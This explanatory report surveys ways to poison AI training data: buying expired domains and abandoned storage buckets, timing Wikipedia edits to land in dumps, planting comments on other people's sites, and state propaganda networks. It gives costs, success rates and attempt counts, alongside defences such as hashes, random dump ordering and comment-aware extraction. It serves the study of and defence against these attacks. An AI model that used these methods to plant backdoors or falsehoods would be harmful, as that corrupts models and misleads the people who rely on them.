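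Over what the paper describes as six months of data, the team counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because the counting rule misses anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses. The billion-image datasets had fewer full downloads than some smaller ones, because people mostly use them to make subsets. A bad image in LAION-2B-en can therefore also reach people who download a subset with a different name.

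To test the damage, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. CLIP models learn to match pictures with text, and can then label a new picture with the words that fit it best. The researchers chose ten words, such as "apple". For each word, they took 1,000 captions that contained it and belonged to images on buyable domains, then replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture, using a different picture for each word. The trained model gave the planted label to 60% of the ten pictures. They also paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset marks as unsafe, and about 90% of those pictures then set off the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

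The attack used only 1,000 altered images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. All twenty targets shared a single training run, so the model saw up to 20,000 altered images, about 0.005% of the dataset. The success rates are rough estimates because they come from one model and ten targets of each kind. But the attacker in this simulation had no control over the captions, whereas earlier attacks on such models assumed that control. The domains for all ten words cost no more than $1,000, or at most ten cents an image.

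### The search for real attacks

Criminals were already buying lapsed domains for purposes such as impersonating defunct banks or serving malware through abandoned scripts. Carlini and colleagues thought it plausible that someone had also used them to poison a dataset, so they looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images.

For CC3M they had the original files. Only one domain with more than ten images fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a squatter who returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison turned up two more, but in both cases the old owner had let the registration lapse, renewed it, and saved the images again in a different form.

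LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files. The researchers compared numerical summaries of the images instead, and by August 2022 found 183 million changed images on 4.2 million domains. They inspected a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious. The CC3M result is fairly strong evidence that nobody had attacked that dataset on any scale. The LAION-400M result is weaker evidence, since a small attack could easily have gone unnoticed on the millions of domains they didn't inspect.

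### Hashes and their price

The remedy is for the dataset's maker to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short string computed from the file. The downloader computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash doesn't match the published one. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

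Hashes protect only people who check them. Of the ten datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig already included hashes of their images, but when Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset checked them. One version of LAION-5B included hashes of each image's address and caption, which stay the same when someone swaps the image.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION (2024) kept the hashes when it reissued its largest list as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links. By then, LAION could also compare them with hashes of known child abuse images and remove suspect links without opening them.

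LAION computed its hashes in early 2023, months after it had collected the links. A hash can only reveal changes made to a file after the hash was computed. If an attacker already controlled a domain by then, LAION would have hashed the attacker's picture, and that picture would pass the check.

The larger drawback of strict hash checks is lost data. Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again in 2023 and compared it with the original 3.3 million files from 2018. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their old hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the surviving images, mostly over harmless changes such as resizing.

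Discarding changed images is less wasteful for some datasets than for others. In FaceScrub, about 70% of the images that could still be downloaded matched the originals, and a face classifier recognised the right person in 88.2% of the rest, so most of the changes were trivial. In PubFig, more than half had changed, and the classifier recognised the right person in only 46.8% of those. Many of them were placeholders or had watermarks over the face, so a developer would want to drop them anyway.

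COYO-700M uses a perceptual hash, which stays the same when someone resizes an image or compresses it slightly. This keeps more of the data usable, but an attacker can design a harmful image to match the hash. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers store the images themselves, which they can do because they chose images they understand to be in the public domain. That restriction excludes most of the web.

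Only some datasets released since then include hashes. *DataComp* (2023), the paper behind CommonPool, lists a SHA-256 hash for each image as a safeguard against poisoning. The Allen Institute for AI provides hashes and checking code with *pixmo-points*, a set of image addresses for teaching models to point at objects. *CHICO* (2026), a dataset of cultural heritage records, also includes hashes with its addresses. But three web datasets that came out after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes.

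*Theia* (2026) downloaded images without hashes from Incidents1M, a list of web addresses for disaster images. It aimed to collect 100,000 pictures, but so many links were dead that its program had to keep drawing replacements from a reserve of 1.7 million. The program rejected partial files and error pages returned in place of images, but neither check would stop a complete, valid picture from a domain's new owner.

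### Abandoned storage and other lapsed names

Cloud storage addresses, like domains, can pass to new owners. Many organisations keep public files in Amazon's cloud storage, in folders called buckets, each with a unique name. If the owner deletes a bucket, someone else can create one with the same name, and old links will lead to the new owner's files.

In *8 Million Requests Later*, the security firm watchTowr describes registering about 150 abandoned Amazon storage buckets for a little over $400, in a project that began in November 2024. In two months the buckets received more than eight million requests for software updates, programs and disk images, including some from government and military networks. Amazon then took over the buckets so that nobody else could register the same names.

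Those requests were for software, and the project did not look at training data. Image datasets could have the same weakness, but the expired-domain figures would not include it, because an abandoned bucket's address usually ends in Amazon's own domain, which has not expired. The shares that Carlini and colleagues measured are therefore a lower limit on the share of addresses that strangers could take over.

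Buying an expired domain can also give the buyer rights on other services. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) explains that Maven Central, a public library of Java software, gives publishing rights to whoever controls the matching domain. The buyer could then release new versions of packages that developers have trusted for years. The paper is about malicious software, but code libraries also supply training data.

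### Whether this reaches language models

Language models learn mainly from stored text, such as Common Crawl's snapshots. The split-view attack does not apply to these snapshots, because someone who buys a domain today can't change what the crawler saved from it last year. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that the text corpora FineWeb, C4 and DCLM all come from Common Crawl's archives.

One result from Carlini and colleagues seems to contradict this. They report that 0.24% of the 276 million entries in RefinedWeb, the corpus for the Falcon language models, are on expired domains, but they do not explain what the entries are. If the entries are the sources of text that the corpus already stores, someone who bought the domains could not change that text.

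Developers keep making new crawls, however, and Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl may revisit an expired domain after someone buys it and save whatever the new owner has put there. No moderator reviews the page first, and it can appear in every later crawl for as long as the owner keeps the domain.

Buying an expired domain may have an advantage over registering a new one. Common Crawl scores domains by how closely links connect them to the rest of the web, and visits high-scoring domains more often (Burns, 2026, *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*). Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl wrote in a reply to Stegrell (2023, *Mixture of questions*) that the score sets how many pages the crawler samples from a domain. Other sites' links to a domain remain after it expires, so a buyer probably inherits much of its score.

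However, Carlini and colleagues observed that Common Crawl seems to lower the priority of domains that fail in several crawls in a row. One of the expired domains they bought accounted for more than 90% of the crawler's recorded visits, and some others had little traffic over three years. But they deliberately set their servers to return errors, so the test can't show how quickly a working site would regain its old priority.

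Even a small amount of captured text can make up a large share of a specialised corpus, so a single bought domain could supply much of a model's training text in a language with little text online. Carlini and colleagues estimate that one megabyte would be 0.00000025% of Common Crawl. If that megabyte passed the filters for CC-100, a multilingual collection, it would be 0.0012% of the English part and 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya.

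No published study appears to have measured how much text in a language-model corpus comes from domains that changed hands, or how often such text survives curation. *LLM Security* (2025), a survey, lists split-view poisoning among the risks to language models, citing the general fact that web content changes. Graf and colleagues come closest to measuring this, but they tracked comments on live sites. In their formula's terms, a domain's buyer is certain to place the content and may have a better than usual chance of having it captured, but the chance that it survives curation is unknown.

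Developers could reduce the risk by checking whether a domain has changed hands since earlier crawls and treating it as a new site if it has. A blocklist of known spam sites would be less useful, since the domain may have a respectable past. In *Echoes of the Past*, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds malicious re-registered domains in companies' network traffic. A similar system could screen a list of pages before a crawl.

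## Wiki edits made just before a snapshot

Unlike the buyer of an expired domain, someone who adds a falsehood to Wikipedia usually has only a few minutes before a volunteer notices and reverts it. Carlini and colleagues call their attack on Wikipedia's snapshots "frontrunning" because the attacker edits an article just before a program copies it into a dataset.

Wikipedia's rules forbid crawlers from scraping the live site. Instead, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, called dumps, and developers build training sets from those. Suppose someone adds a false sentence to the article on beekeeping and a volunteer reverts it ten minutes later. If the dump program copied the article during those ten minutes, the sentence stays in that dump, because a reversion changes only the live article.

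Wikimedia deletes its dumps after about six months, according to the description of *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, a set of files that researchers saved for that reason. By then, developers may have copied the text into training sets that last much longer. The Wikipedia text in *Olmo 3* dates from March 2023, more than two and a half years before the model's report came out.

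### The chance of getting into a dump

In 2022, the dump program took nearly a day to copy the English Wikipedia, so it copied some articles many hours after others. An edit made at a random moment would probably be removed before the program copied the article. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict when the program would copy a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes.

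They then measured how long bad edits last. They searched all edits to the English edition between January 2021 and June 2022 for reversions, which they identified by the words editors use when they undo a change. Editors reverted about half of the bad edits within five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour and about 10% more than a day.

A timed edit fails if the program has already copied the article or if someone reverts the edit before the program copies it. Allowing for both, the team estimated that 6.5% of attempts would get into an English dump. This is much lower than 32% because the team counted an attempt as a failure whenever the program might already have copied the article.

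The paper's 6.5% figure makes more sense as the chance that a single attempt succeeds than as a share of Wikipedia's documents, because nobody could edit every article in a day. It is still too high for a large campaign, because the calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on addresses that vandals use. The team also chose the best timing with hindsight. However, the calculation allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again.

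Carlini and colleagues did not edit Wikipedia because they thought it unethical to vandalise it for a study. Their figures therefore come from other people's bad edits, many of which were probably cruder than a careful attacker's. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. There seems to be no public record of anyone exploiting it.

The same analysis of 35 other language editions gave estimated success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than the English edition. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the timing more predictable.

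Editions with the lowest estimates may still be vulnerable. In editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the team could not tell precisely when the program had copied each article, so its cautious method produced very low figures. Attacks on these editions could also do more damage, because multilingual training sets often depend more on Wikipedia than English ones do. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

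### Random order and a day's delay

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. One is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't tell when the program will reach a particular page and has to keep the bad edit in place throughout the run. They put the average time to detect vandalism on the English edition at 2.5 hours. If the run lasts 24 hours, the share of articles that this protects is:

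1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

This calculation is a little optimistic. About a tenth of the bad edits in their data lasted more than a day, and those would get into the dump whatever order the articles were saved in. Some that lasted several hours would get in too. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit.

The share of bad edits that would get past this defence, 10%, is higher than the 6.5% success rate the team estimated without it because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate for an attacker whose predictions are often off by half an hour. An attacker with better predictions would do much better against the fixed order, and random order would remove that advantage.

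The other defence is to hold the copied articles for a day before releasing the dump, and to apply any reversions that trusted editors make in that time. Lengthening the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia would have to ignore changes from anyone else, because attackers could use the delay to delete good text.

The figures for both defences come from edits that someone eventually reverted, so they omit edits that nobody noticed. They are also averages for the whole English edition. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could choose quiet articles, or languages with few moderators, where bad edits last longer.

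Developers could get much of the benefit of a delay without waiting for Wikimedia to act. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so a developer using an old dump can check whether editors soon reverted the dump's version of an article and, if so, use the corrected text. For a dump as old as the one used for Olmo 3, this check could find almost every bad edit that editors had since corrected. The Olmo 3 team describes removing Wikipedia's formatting and dropping pages of 25 words or fewer, but doesn't describe a check of this kind.

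### Wikimedia's changes since the study

Wikimedia used to make dumps on the 1st and 20th of each month and now makes them only on the 1st, according to a reply in *SQL metadata files problem* on Phabricator, the public site where Wikimedia's engineers track their work. The decision dates from January 2026 and appears in Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Wikimedia also began publishing files in a new format and advised users to switch to them from the old full-history and current-page files. It kept the old file that contains mainly articles, the obvious one to use for training text.

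The new files come from an internal table of current page versions that Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). Wikimedia's engineers wanted more stable files and lower computing costs. They did not present the change as a defence against poisoning, and they did not announce random ordering or a review period with it. An attacker now has about half as many dumps to target each year, but a developer is more likely to use any given one. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how predictable the new files' timing is.

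Companies can also get the text from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which gives free accounts a fresh snapshot each month and offers a stream of every change as it happens. A company that uses the stream to keep its copy up to date will receive the reversion as well as the bad edit. The reversion corrects the company's copy, but not a model already trained on the bad version.

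The service supplies credibility signals, which could help a company decide which edits to trust. These include the age of the editor's account and the number of edits the editor has made. In May 2024, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog*, the service added a score from a new model that estimates how likely someone is to revert an edit. *What are Credibility Signals* explains that the signals are not filters, so each customer has to decide what to leave out.

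Filtering by the revert score alone would remove good edits along with bad ones. In one of Wikimedia Enterprise's examples, an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics has an estimated 72% chance of being reverted. The editor had made 1,632 edits and described this one as an attempt to simplify one cell of the article's summary table.

The signals also show whether an article is protected, meaning that only people with certain editing rights can change it. Administrators protect articles at particular risk of vandalism, such as those on subjects in the news. This prevents most outsiders from editing some obvious targets, but articles that attract little attention usually stay open to everyone. An article protected in one language may also be open in another.

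### Hoaxes and captured editions

An attacker needs good timing only if someone is likely to revert the edit. A falsehood will be in every dump until someone notices it. In August 2020, editors removed an article about an invented mammal after 14 years and 9 months, which made it the longest-lived hoax on record at the time, according to The Signpost (2020), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers.

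A biography of an invented American composer lasted even longer. A musician wrote it in June 2008 to accompany a performance at a film festival, and an editor discovered the hoax only in February 2026. The page had less than one human visit a day, and no other article linked to it. Having so few readers probably protected the hoax, but it would not have kept the page out of a training set, because a dump includes every article.

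Other hoaxes spread beyond Wikipedia. From 2012 to 2022, Wikipedia falsely credited Alan MacMasters with inventing the electric toaster, and several newspapers repeated the claim. Web crawlers can collect those newspaper articles, so the claim may reach a training set even if the developer uses a corrected Wikipedia dump. A hoax deleted from one language edition may also remain in others. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Australian god, remained in the Polish edition and several others after English editors had removed him.

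*Hoaxpedia* (2024) collects 311 proven hoax articles. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) uses a smaller list, in which most hoaxes date from 2005 to 2007 and the number falls from 2008. Better checks on new articles probably explain much of that fall, but the list contains only hoaxes that someone has found, and some later hoaxes may still be online undetected.

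Editors can also be slow to correct plausible errors that nobody planted. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes an analysis of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to withdrawn scientific papers. When a citation predated the withdrawal, editors took a median of 3.68 years to correct it. Some people are also paid to make changes that last. Pacifici (2026), in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, relays the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's report on one firm that does this.

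A few people can decide what stays in a small Wikipedia edition. For much of the 2010s, a group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia, blocked editors who disagreed with them and played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist wartime government. The Wikimedia Foundation published a review in 2021. In 2020, it emerged that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 of the Scots Wikipedia's articles, apparently with good intentions. Random ordering and a day's delay would not have helped in either case, because those defences depend on editors who recognise bad text and are free to remove it.

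### Wikipedia's weight in training

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern pretraining corpus. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up 0.067% of the documents in the pool from which the Olmo 3 team drew its pretraining mix. The final mix contains only about two thirds of their text, used once. But Wikipedia's share varies a lot between training sets and is much larger in some midtraining mixes. The table includes figures from *OLMo-Detect* and from *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model.

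| Training data | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|
| BERT | more than 75% of words |
| The Pile | 1.5% |
| K2-V2 | 0.9%, plus another 0.9% from a set called Wikipedia-Extended |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 0.04% of tokens, including Wikibooks |
| OLMo 2, midtraining | 3.6% to 7.1% of tokens, depending on the mix, including Wikibooks |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3% of tokens, all model-written questions based on Wikipedia |

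Developers often repeat text they consider good. The largest of the three OLMo 2 midtraining mixes includes all of Wikipedia four times, and the model has already seen it in pretraining. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on a corpus of openly licensed text, reports that the corpus's developers assumed their smaller sources were high quality and repeated them six times per trillion training tokens. Wikimedia Enterprise suggests that model developers may want to include Wikipedia several times.

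Wikipedia's small share of the training data probably gives little protection against simple backdoors, which seem to depend on the number of poisoned documents. Repeating a poisoned article during training might strengthen the effect, but it is unclear whether a model learns as much from seeing one poisoned article four times as from seeing four different ones.

Wikipedia text is also more likely to survive curation than text from most web pages. If 6.5% of timed edits reach a dump and two thirds of the dump reaches the final mix, as in Olmo 3, a timed edit has about a 4% chance of inclusion, compared with 0.13% for a web comment. But the 4% applies only if the developer uses that particular dump. If the attacker has to guess which of a year's twelve dumps the developer will use, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

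Even if the attacker targeted the right dump, getting 250 altered articles into the training data would take nearly 6,000 edits. The attacker could not spread them over several months, because an edit reverted after one dump would be missing from the next. Thousands of bad edits in a day would very likely lead to bans, so a large attack through Wikipedia dumps looks impractical, at least on the English edition.

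Planting a false claim about an obscure subject is a more plausible attack, because a single article may make up most of a model's training data on that subject, with little elsewhere to contradict it. If nobody is watching the article, the claim may also stay there for years, and changes to how Wikimedia makes its dumps would not remove it.

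## Comments and forum posts on other people's sites

Many sites let readers write on their pages, so an outsider can place text on a respectable website owned by someone else without buying a domain or editing an encyclopedia. Graf and colleagues call this route third-party content injection.

Suppose a stranger comments under the beekeeper's article that honey cures hay fever. The site's software puts the comment into the page's code, so a crawler saves the article and the comment as one document. Later filters also judge whole documents, so a 40-word comment under a good 1,500-word article will usually be kept or removed along with the article. The stranger benefits from everything that got the beekeeper's site into the crawl, including links from other sites and its absence from spam blocklists.

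### How many comments get through

Graf and colleagues estimated how often this works using 181,857 pages from 200 archive files in Common Crawl's December 2025 release. They scanned the pages for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced readers' comments with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the text extractor and filters used for Olmo 3. The table shows how many of a million pages would remain after each step at the rates they measured.

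| Step | Share that passes | Left from 1 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The test comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Each percentage is a share of the pages left after the previous step. Together, the three filters keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and about 0.13% of the original million remain. The team also removed duplicate pages, which made no difference.

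Most of the losses had little to do with the planted text. Only 7.2% of the pages passed the filters with the readers' own comments in place, compared with 5.5% with planted comments. The researchers conclude that planted comments have no significant effect on filtering. That seems too strong, since the difference is a loss of about a quarter, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it if the test covered all of the several thousand comment pages in the sample. But the filters were not designed to single out planted comments, and they clearly did not do so.

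The English filters removed about 60% of the pages that reached them. A developer of a multilingual model would keep many of those pages, so the estimate may be too low for such a model. Graf and colleagues warn that languages with little online text are especially exposed, as they are with expired domains.

### From 0.13% to a number of posts

At this rate, an attacker would have to make about 190,000 attempts to get the 250 documents needed for the gibberish backdoor into a training set. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach up to a million pages.

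The figure of 190,000 includes every page the attacker tries, and 96.6% of those have no comments. The attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments. An attacker who could recognise suitable pages in advance would find the task much easier.

The 3.4% overstates how many pages an attacker could use, because it counts pages that display comments, and many of those will not accept a new one from a stranger. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment software, the researchers found that only about 84,000, or 23%, had a form that anyone could use without an account. If the same share applied to the 3.4%, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages. This estimate is rough because the two counts come from different samples and the researchers do not reconcile them. Graf and colleagues also point out that a site may have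 protection against automated posting that doesn't show in a saved copy of the page.

The simulation also skipped the wait for the crawler by putting each comment into a page that Common Crawl had already saved. A real comment has to stay up until the crawler returns, which may take months, and the site's owner may delete it first. The 71.9% in the table measures only how often the extractor keeps a comment that is already in the saved page.

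Comments may also be too short for the attack to work. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, while the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments contained about 420,000. If the number of poisoned tokens matters as much as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 included comments to match that total, which would mean attempting more than six million pages at the 0.13% rate. The agent backdoor failed even with about 50,000 tokens, which is a reason to doubt that 250 short comments would have much effect.

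Graf and colleagues argue that poisoning 0.13% of Common Crawl would affect more data than Wikipedia contains, but this holds only if an attacker tries to poison every one of the billions of pages in the crawl.

The estimate also depends on one pipeline. Common Crawl supplies about 97% of the documents available to the Olmo 3 team and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open corpora, so one captured comment could end up in several training sets. But each corpus has its own filters, and commercial developers' crawlers may visit different pages at different times. The test left out a later step in which the Olmo 3 pipeline removes repeated passages. For an anonymous stranger posting on ordinary websites, 0.13% is probably too high, perhaps several times too high.

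### Why advertisements fail

Advertisers can also pay to put words on thousands of other people's sites at once. Much online advertising is programmatic, which means that an automated exchange chooses the advertisement while the page loads, and the site's owner does not approve each one. Graf and colleagues tested this as a way to plant text in training data and found that it doesn't work, though it looks easier than writing comments.

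Common Crawl saves the code that a site's server sends but does not run the scripts in it. Advertising slots are still empty at that point, because a script in the reader's browser normally starts the auction that fills them. The researchers examined more than a million slots on 330,567 pages from the December 2025 release. Of these, 92.9% were empty placeholders and 0.15% were image banners with no text. The researchers found no text advertisements, though they could not classify the other 6.9% of slots.

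Some crawlers run a page's scripts, as a browser does. The team collected 10,000 of the pages again with such a crawler and found 40,746 advertising slots. About three quarters now held an advertisement inside an iframe, a separate document embedded in the page. Browsers prevent a page from reading an iframe from another company's server, so the advertiser's words did not appear in the page's own text. Another 5.6% of the slots did put text in the page. The researchers read this text and found that about two thirds was topic suggestions that Google shows when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray program code.

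Crawlers usually collect comments more reliably than advertisements because the site's own server writes comments into the page. They might miss comments that load from another company's server, just as they can miss advertisements in iframes. Advertising companies use iframes to keep their material separate from the site around it, and any protection this gives AI developers is incidental. A crawler that opened each iframe, or read the words in a picture of the whole page, could still collect the advertisements.

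Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and banners that a publisher sells directly. These are hard to buy in large numbers because the publisher approves what appears. But a sponsored article is ordinary page text, so its format would not keep it out of a crawl.

### Forums and their licences

Outsiders write nearly all the text on a forum page. The owners of the largest forums also sell the contents to AI developers, so posts can reach developers without passing through Common Crawl. The 0.13% estimate does not apply to these licensed copies. A post that stays up is likely to be in the licensed data, and whether it is used for training then depends on the developer.

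Reddit, a site of many volunteer-moderated communities, had more than 27 billion posts and comments in the third quarter of 2026 (Fischer, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, 2026). In February 2024 it announced a licence with Google, reportedly for $60 million a year (Columbia Journalism Review, *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game*, 2025), though neither company disclosed the terms (Engadget, *Reddit is licensing its content to Google*). Reddit made a deal with OpenAI later that year, also reportedly for $60 million a year (Sherwood News, *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI*). OpenAI's licence lets it train models on Reddit's content (Quartz, 2026).

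On an earnings call in July 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, listed training as one of several uses of Reddit's content, along with post-training "to teach models how to talk", grounding (a form of retrieval) and search (Reddit, 2026). In post-training, as in midtraining, a single planted post would make up a larger share of the data than in pretraining.

Reddit's data licences are close to renewal. Mythos' *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, a digest of Reddit's filings that doesn't name the customers, reports that the company signed agreements worth $203 million in January 2024, with terms of two to three years. Any that Reddit has not renewed will expire by January 2027. Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025) described early talks about a successor agreement, and Sherwood News adds that Reddit wanted a price that could change over time.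 Reddit's shares fell 21% in the summer of 2026 when it reported its results without announcing any new agreements, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

On the July call, an analyst asked Huffman whether Reddit might stop licensing its data to Google and OpenAI in 2027. He answered that "the range of outcomes is wide". Mythos reports that at the end of September, Reddit had $30.5 million of contracted revenue due in 2027, mostly from content licences. That equals only about two months of revenue for the part of the business that includes licensing, which brought in $130 million in the first nine months of 2026.

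Reddit is also making its pages harder to copy without a licence. On 29 October 2026, it announced that it would become a mainly logged-in site, starting with tests outside the United States. In the second quarter, 77.7 million of its 130.3 million daily visitors were not logged in, according to *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* (Rijo, 2026). Huffman wrote that most unauthorised copying happens through the pages those visitors see. People who follow a link or search result will still be able to read that post, so crawlers may keep some access.

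The change restricts who can copy Reddit's content without restricting who can post there. Commenting already requires an account, and Fischer reports that Reddit will not ask for real names. Huffman also wrote that commercial deals let Reddit decide what the data "can and can't be used for" and how others present it. Such terms protect Reddit and its users from misuse by licensees, but the licensed data could still include false posts.

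Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has a similar business, selling its contents through a data licensing product formerly called OverflowAPI (Stack Overflow, 2025). In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*, its chief executive names Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft as data partners, but the article gives no prices or contract dates. He also mentions data marketplaces such as Snowflake and Databricks, through which answers may reach companies that have no agreement with Stack Overflow. Its owner, Prosus, has called the site's data essential for training coding assistants, according to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*. Prosus has an interest in that view, but working code with explanations is plainly useful for the purpose.

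### Votes, moderators and covert posting

Developers could also use votes, the age of an account and moderators' decisions to choose between forum posts. In 2019, OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an early language model, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, a score based on votes. A rule like this removes links that nobody liked, but it does little against a group whose members vote for one another's posts, and it may favour a popular falsehood over an unpopular correction. Google's contract with Reddit is private, so outsiders can't check it to see which of these signals Google receives or has to respect.

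As with a Wikipedia dump, a delay before copying a discussion gives people time to remove bad content. A developer who copies a discussion a month after it ends won't collect whatever the moderators removed in that month. But AI companies also pay for recent material, which people have had less time to identify as false. Reddit's chief operating officer promotes its collection as "extremely vast and fresh".

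In May 2024, some Stack Overflow users protested the site's deal with OpenAI by openly altering their old answers to spoil the licensed data. Moderators restored the originals, and the site barred users from deleting answers, according to The Verge's *Stack Overflow is feeding programmers’ answers to AI*. The moderators could reverse the edits because the protest was open and they had earlier versions. A new answer with a subtle mistake would be harder to deal with, because there would be no correct version to restore.

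Covert posting can last much longer. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit community for debate, to measure how persuasive they were. The moderators found out when the researchers told them. The experiment was aimed at human readers and provides no evidence about what any model learned, but it shows that one small team could post far more than 250 comments in a busy, moderated forum where every writer needs an account.

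Organised groups work on a larger scale. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that models risk taking in what troll farms write, and may take in more of it than people, who get bored by repetition. Deduplication weakens that argument for exact copies, but it would miss posts that make the same claim in different words, which a language model can easily write. The paper makes a general case and does not trace any false claim from a particular forum into a model.

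Planted posts are easier to hide on forums this large. Reddit gained about a billion posts and comments between the first and second quarters of 2026, so 250 planted ones would have been about one in every four million.

### What sites and developers can do

Graf and colleagues suggest that site owners lower the chance of a page accepting planted text by requiring an account to post, limiting how fast anyone can post, and using moderation tools that flag repetitive or unusual comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, was present on 85% of the pages with comment software, so changing its default settings could protect a large part of the web without millions of site owners each having to act.

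Many sites have already taken the first of these steps or have closed their comments. The researchers found that about 77% of pages with comment software had no form that visitors could use without an account. Site owners presumably did this to keep out spam, not to protect training data. The Zurich experiment showed that requiring accounts is a limited defence. It makes posting on thousands of unrelated sites hard, but posting thousands of times on one forum is still much easier.

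A developer can act without waiting for site owners, for example by using comment-aware extraction, in which the program that turns a page into plain text drops the comments or filters them more strictly. Resiliparse, the extractor in Graf and colleagues' test, and Trafilatura, another common extractor, already have settings that leave out comment sections, although neither can recognise every one. On news sites and blogs, a developer would lose little data this way, since only 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments. Forums would need separate treatment because their comments are the content the developer wants.

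Another option is to give less weight to pages with open forms, or to flag them for closer inspection. This would catch comments that the extractor misses, but it would also penalise the beekeeper's article for something a stranger might write under it.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating new user-written text as riskier. New comments are normal on any active page, so the comparison would work better for finding patterns, such as the same claim appearing under hundreds of unrelated articles in one month. It also requires an earlier copy, which doesn't exist for the many pages each crawl visits for the first time.

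Graf and colleagues did not test any of these remedies, so their paper does not show how much planted text or good text they would remove. They write that current pipelines work mainly on whole documents and do not separate comments from the main text. The Olmo 3 extractor kept 72% of the test comments, so that pipeline does not routinely strip them. Some commercial developers may already treat comments differently without having disclosed it.

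## Propaganda networks, state media and paid publishing

Governments and publicity firms can afford their own sites, so unlike people who comment on other sites, they do not depend on an owner who can delete what they post. They can almost always publish their content, but a crawler may not collect the pages, and a developer may not keep them in the training data. Many of these sites belong to known campaigns, so researchers can look for their text in crawls, training sets and the output of finished models.

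### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It launched in April 2022, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites copy all their content from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic commentators.

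NewsGuard counted about 150 sites in early 2025. A year later, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) put the number at nearly 300 and reported that the network had published 6.3 million articles in 2025. Few people read the sites. NewsGuard's report gives one English-language site an estimated 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers.

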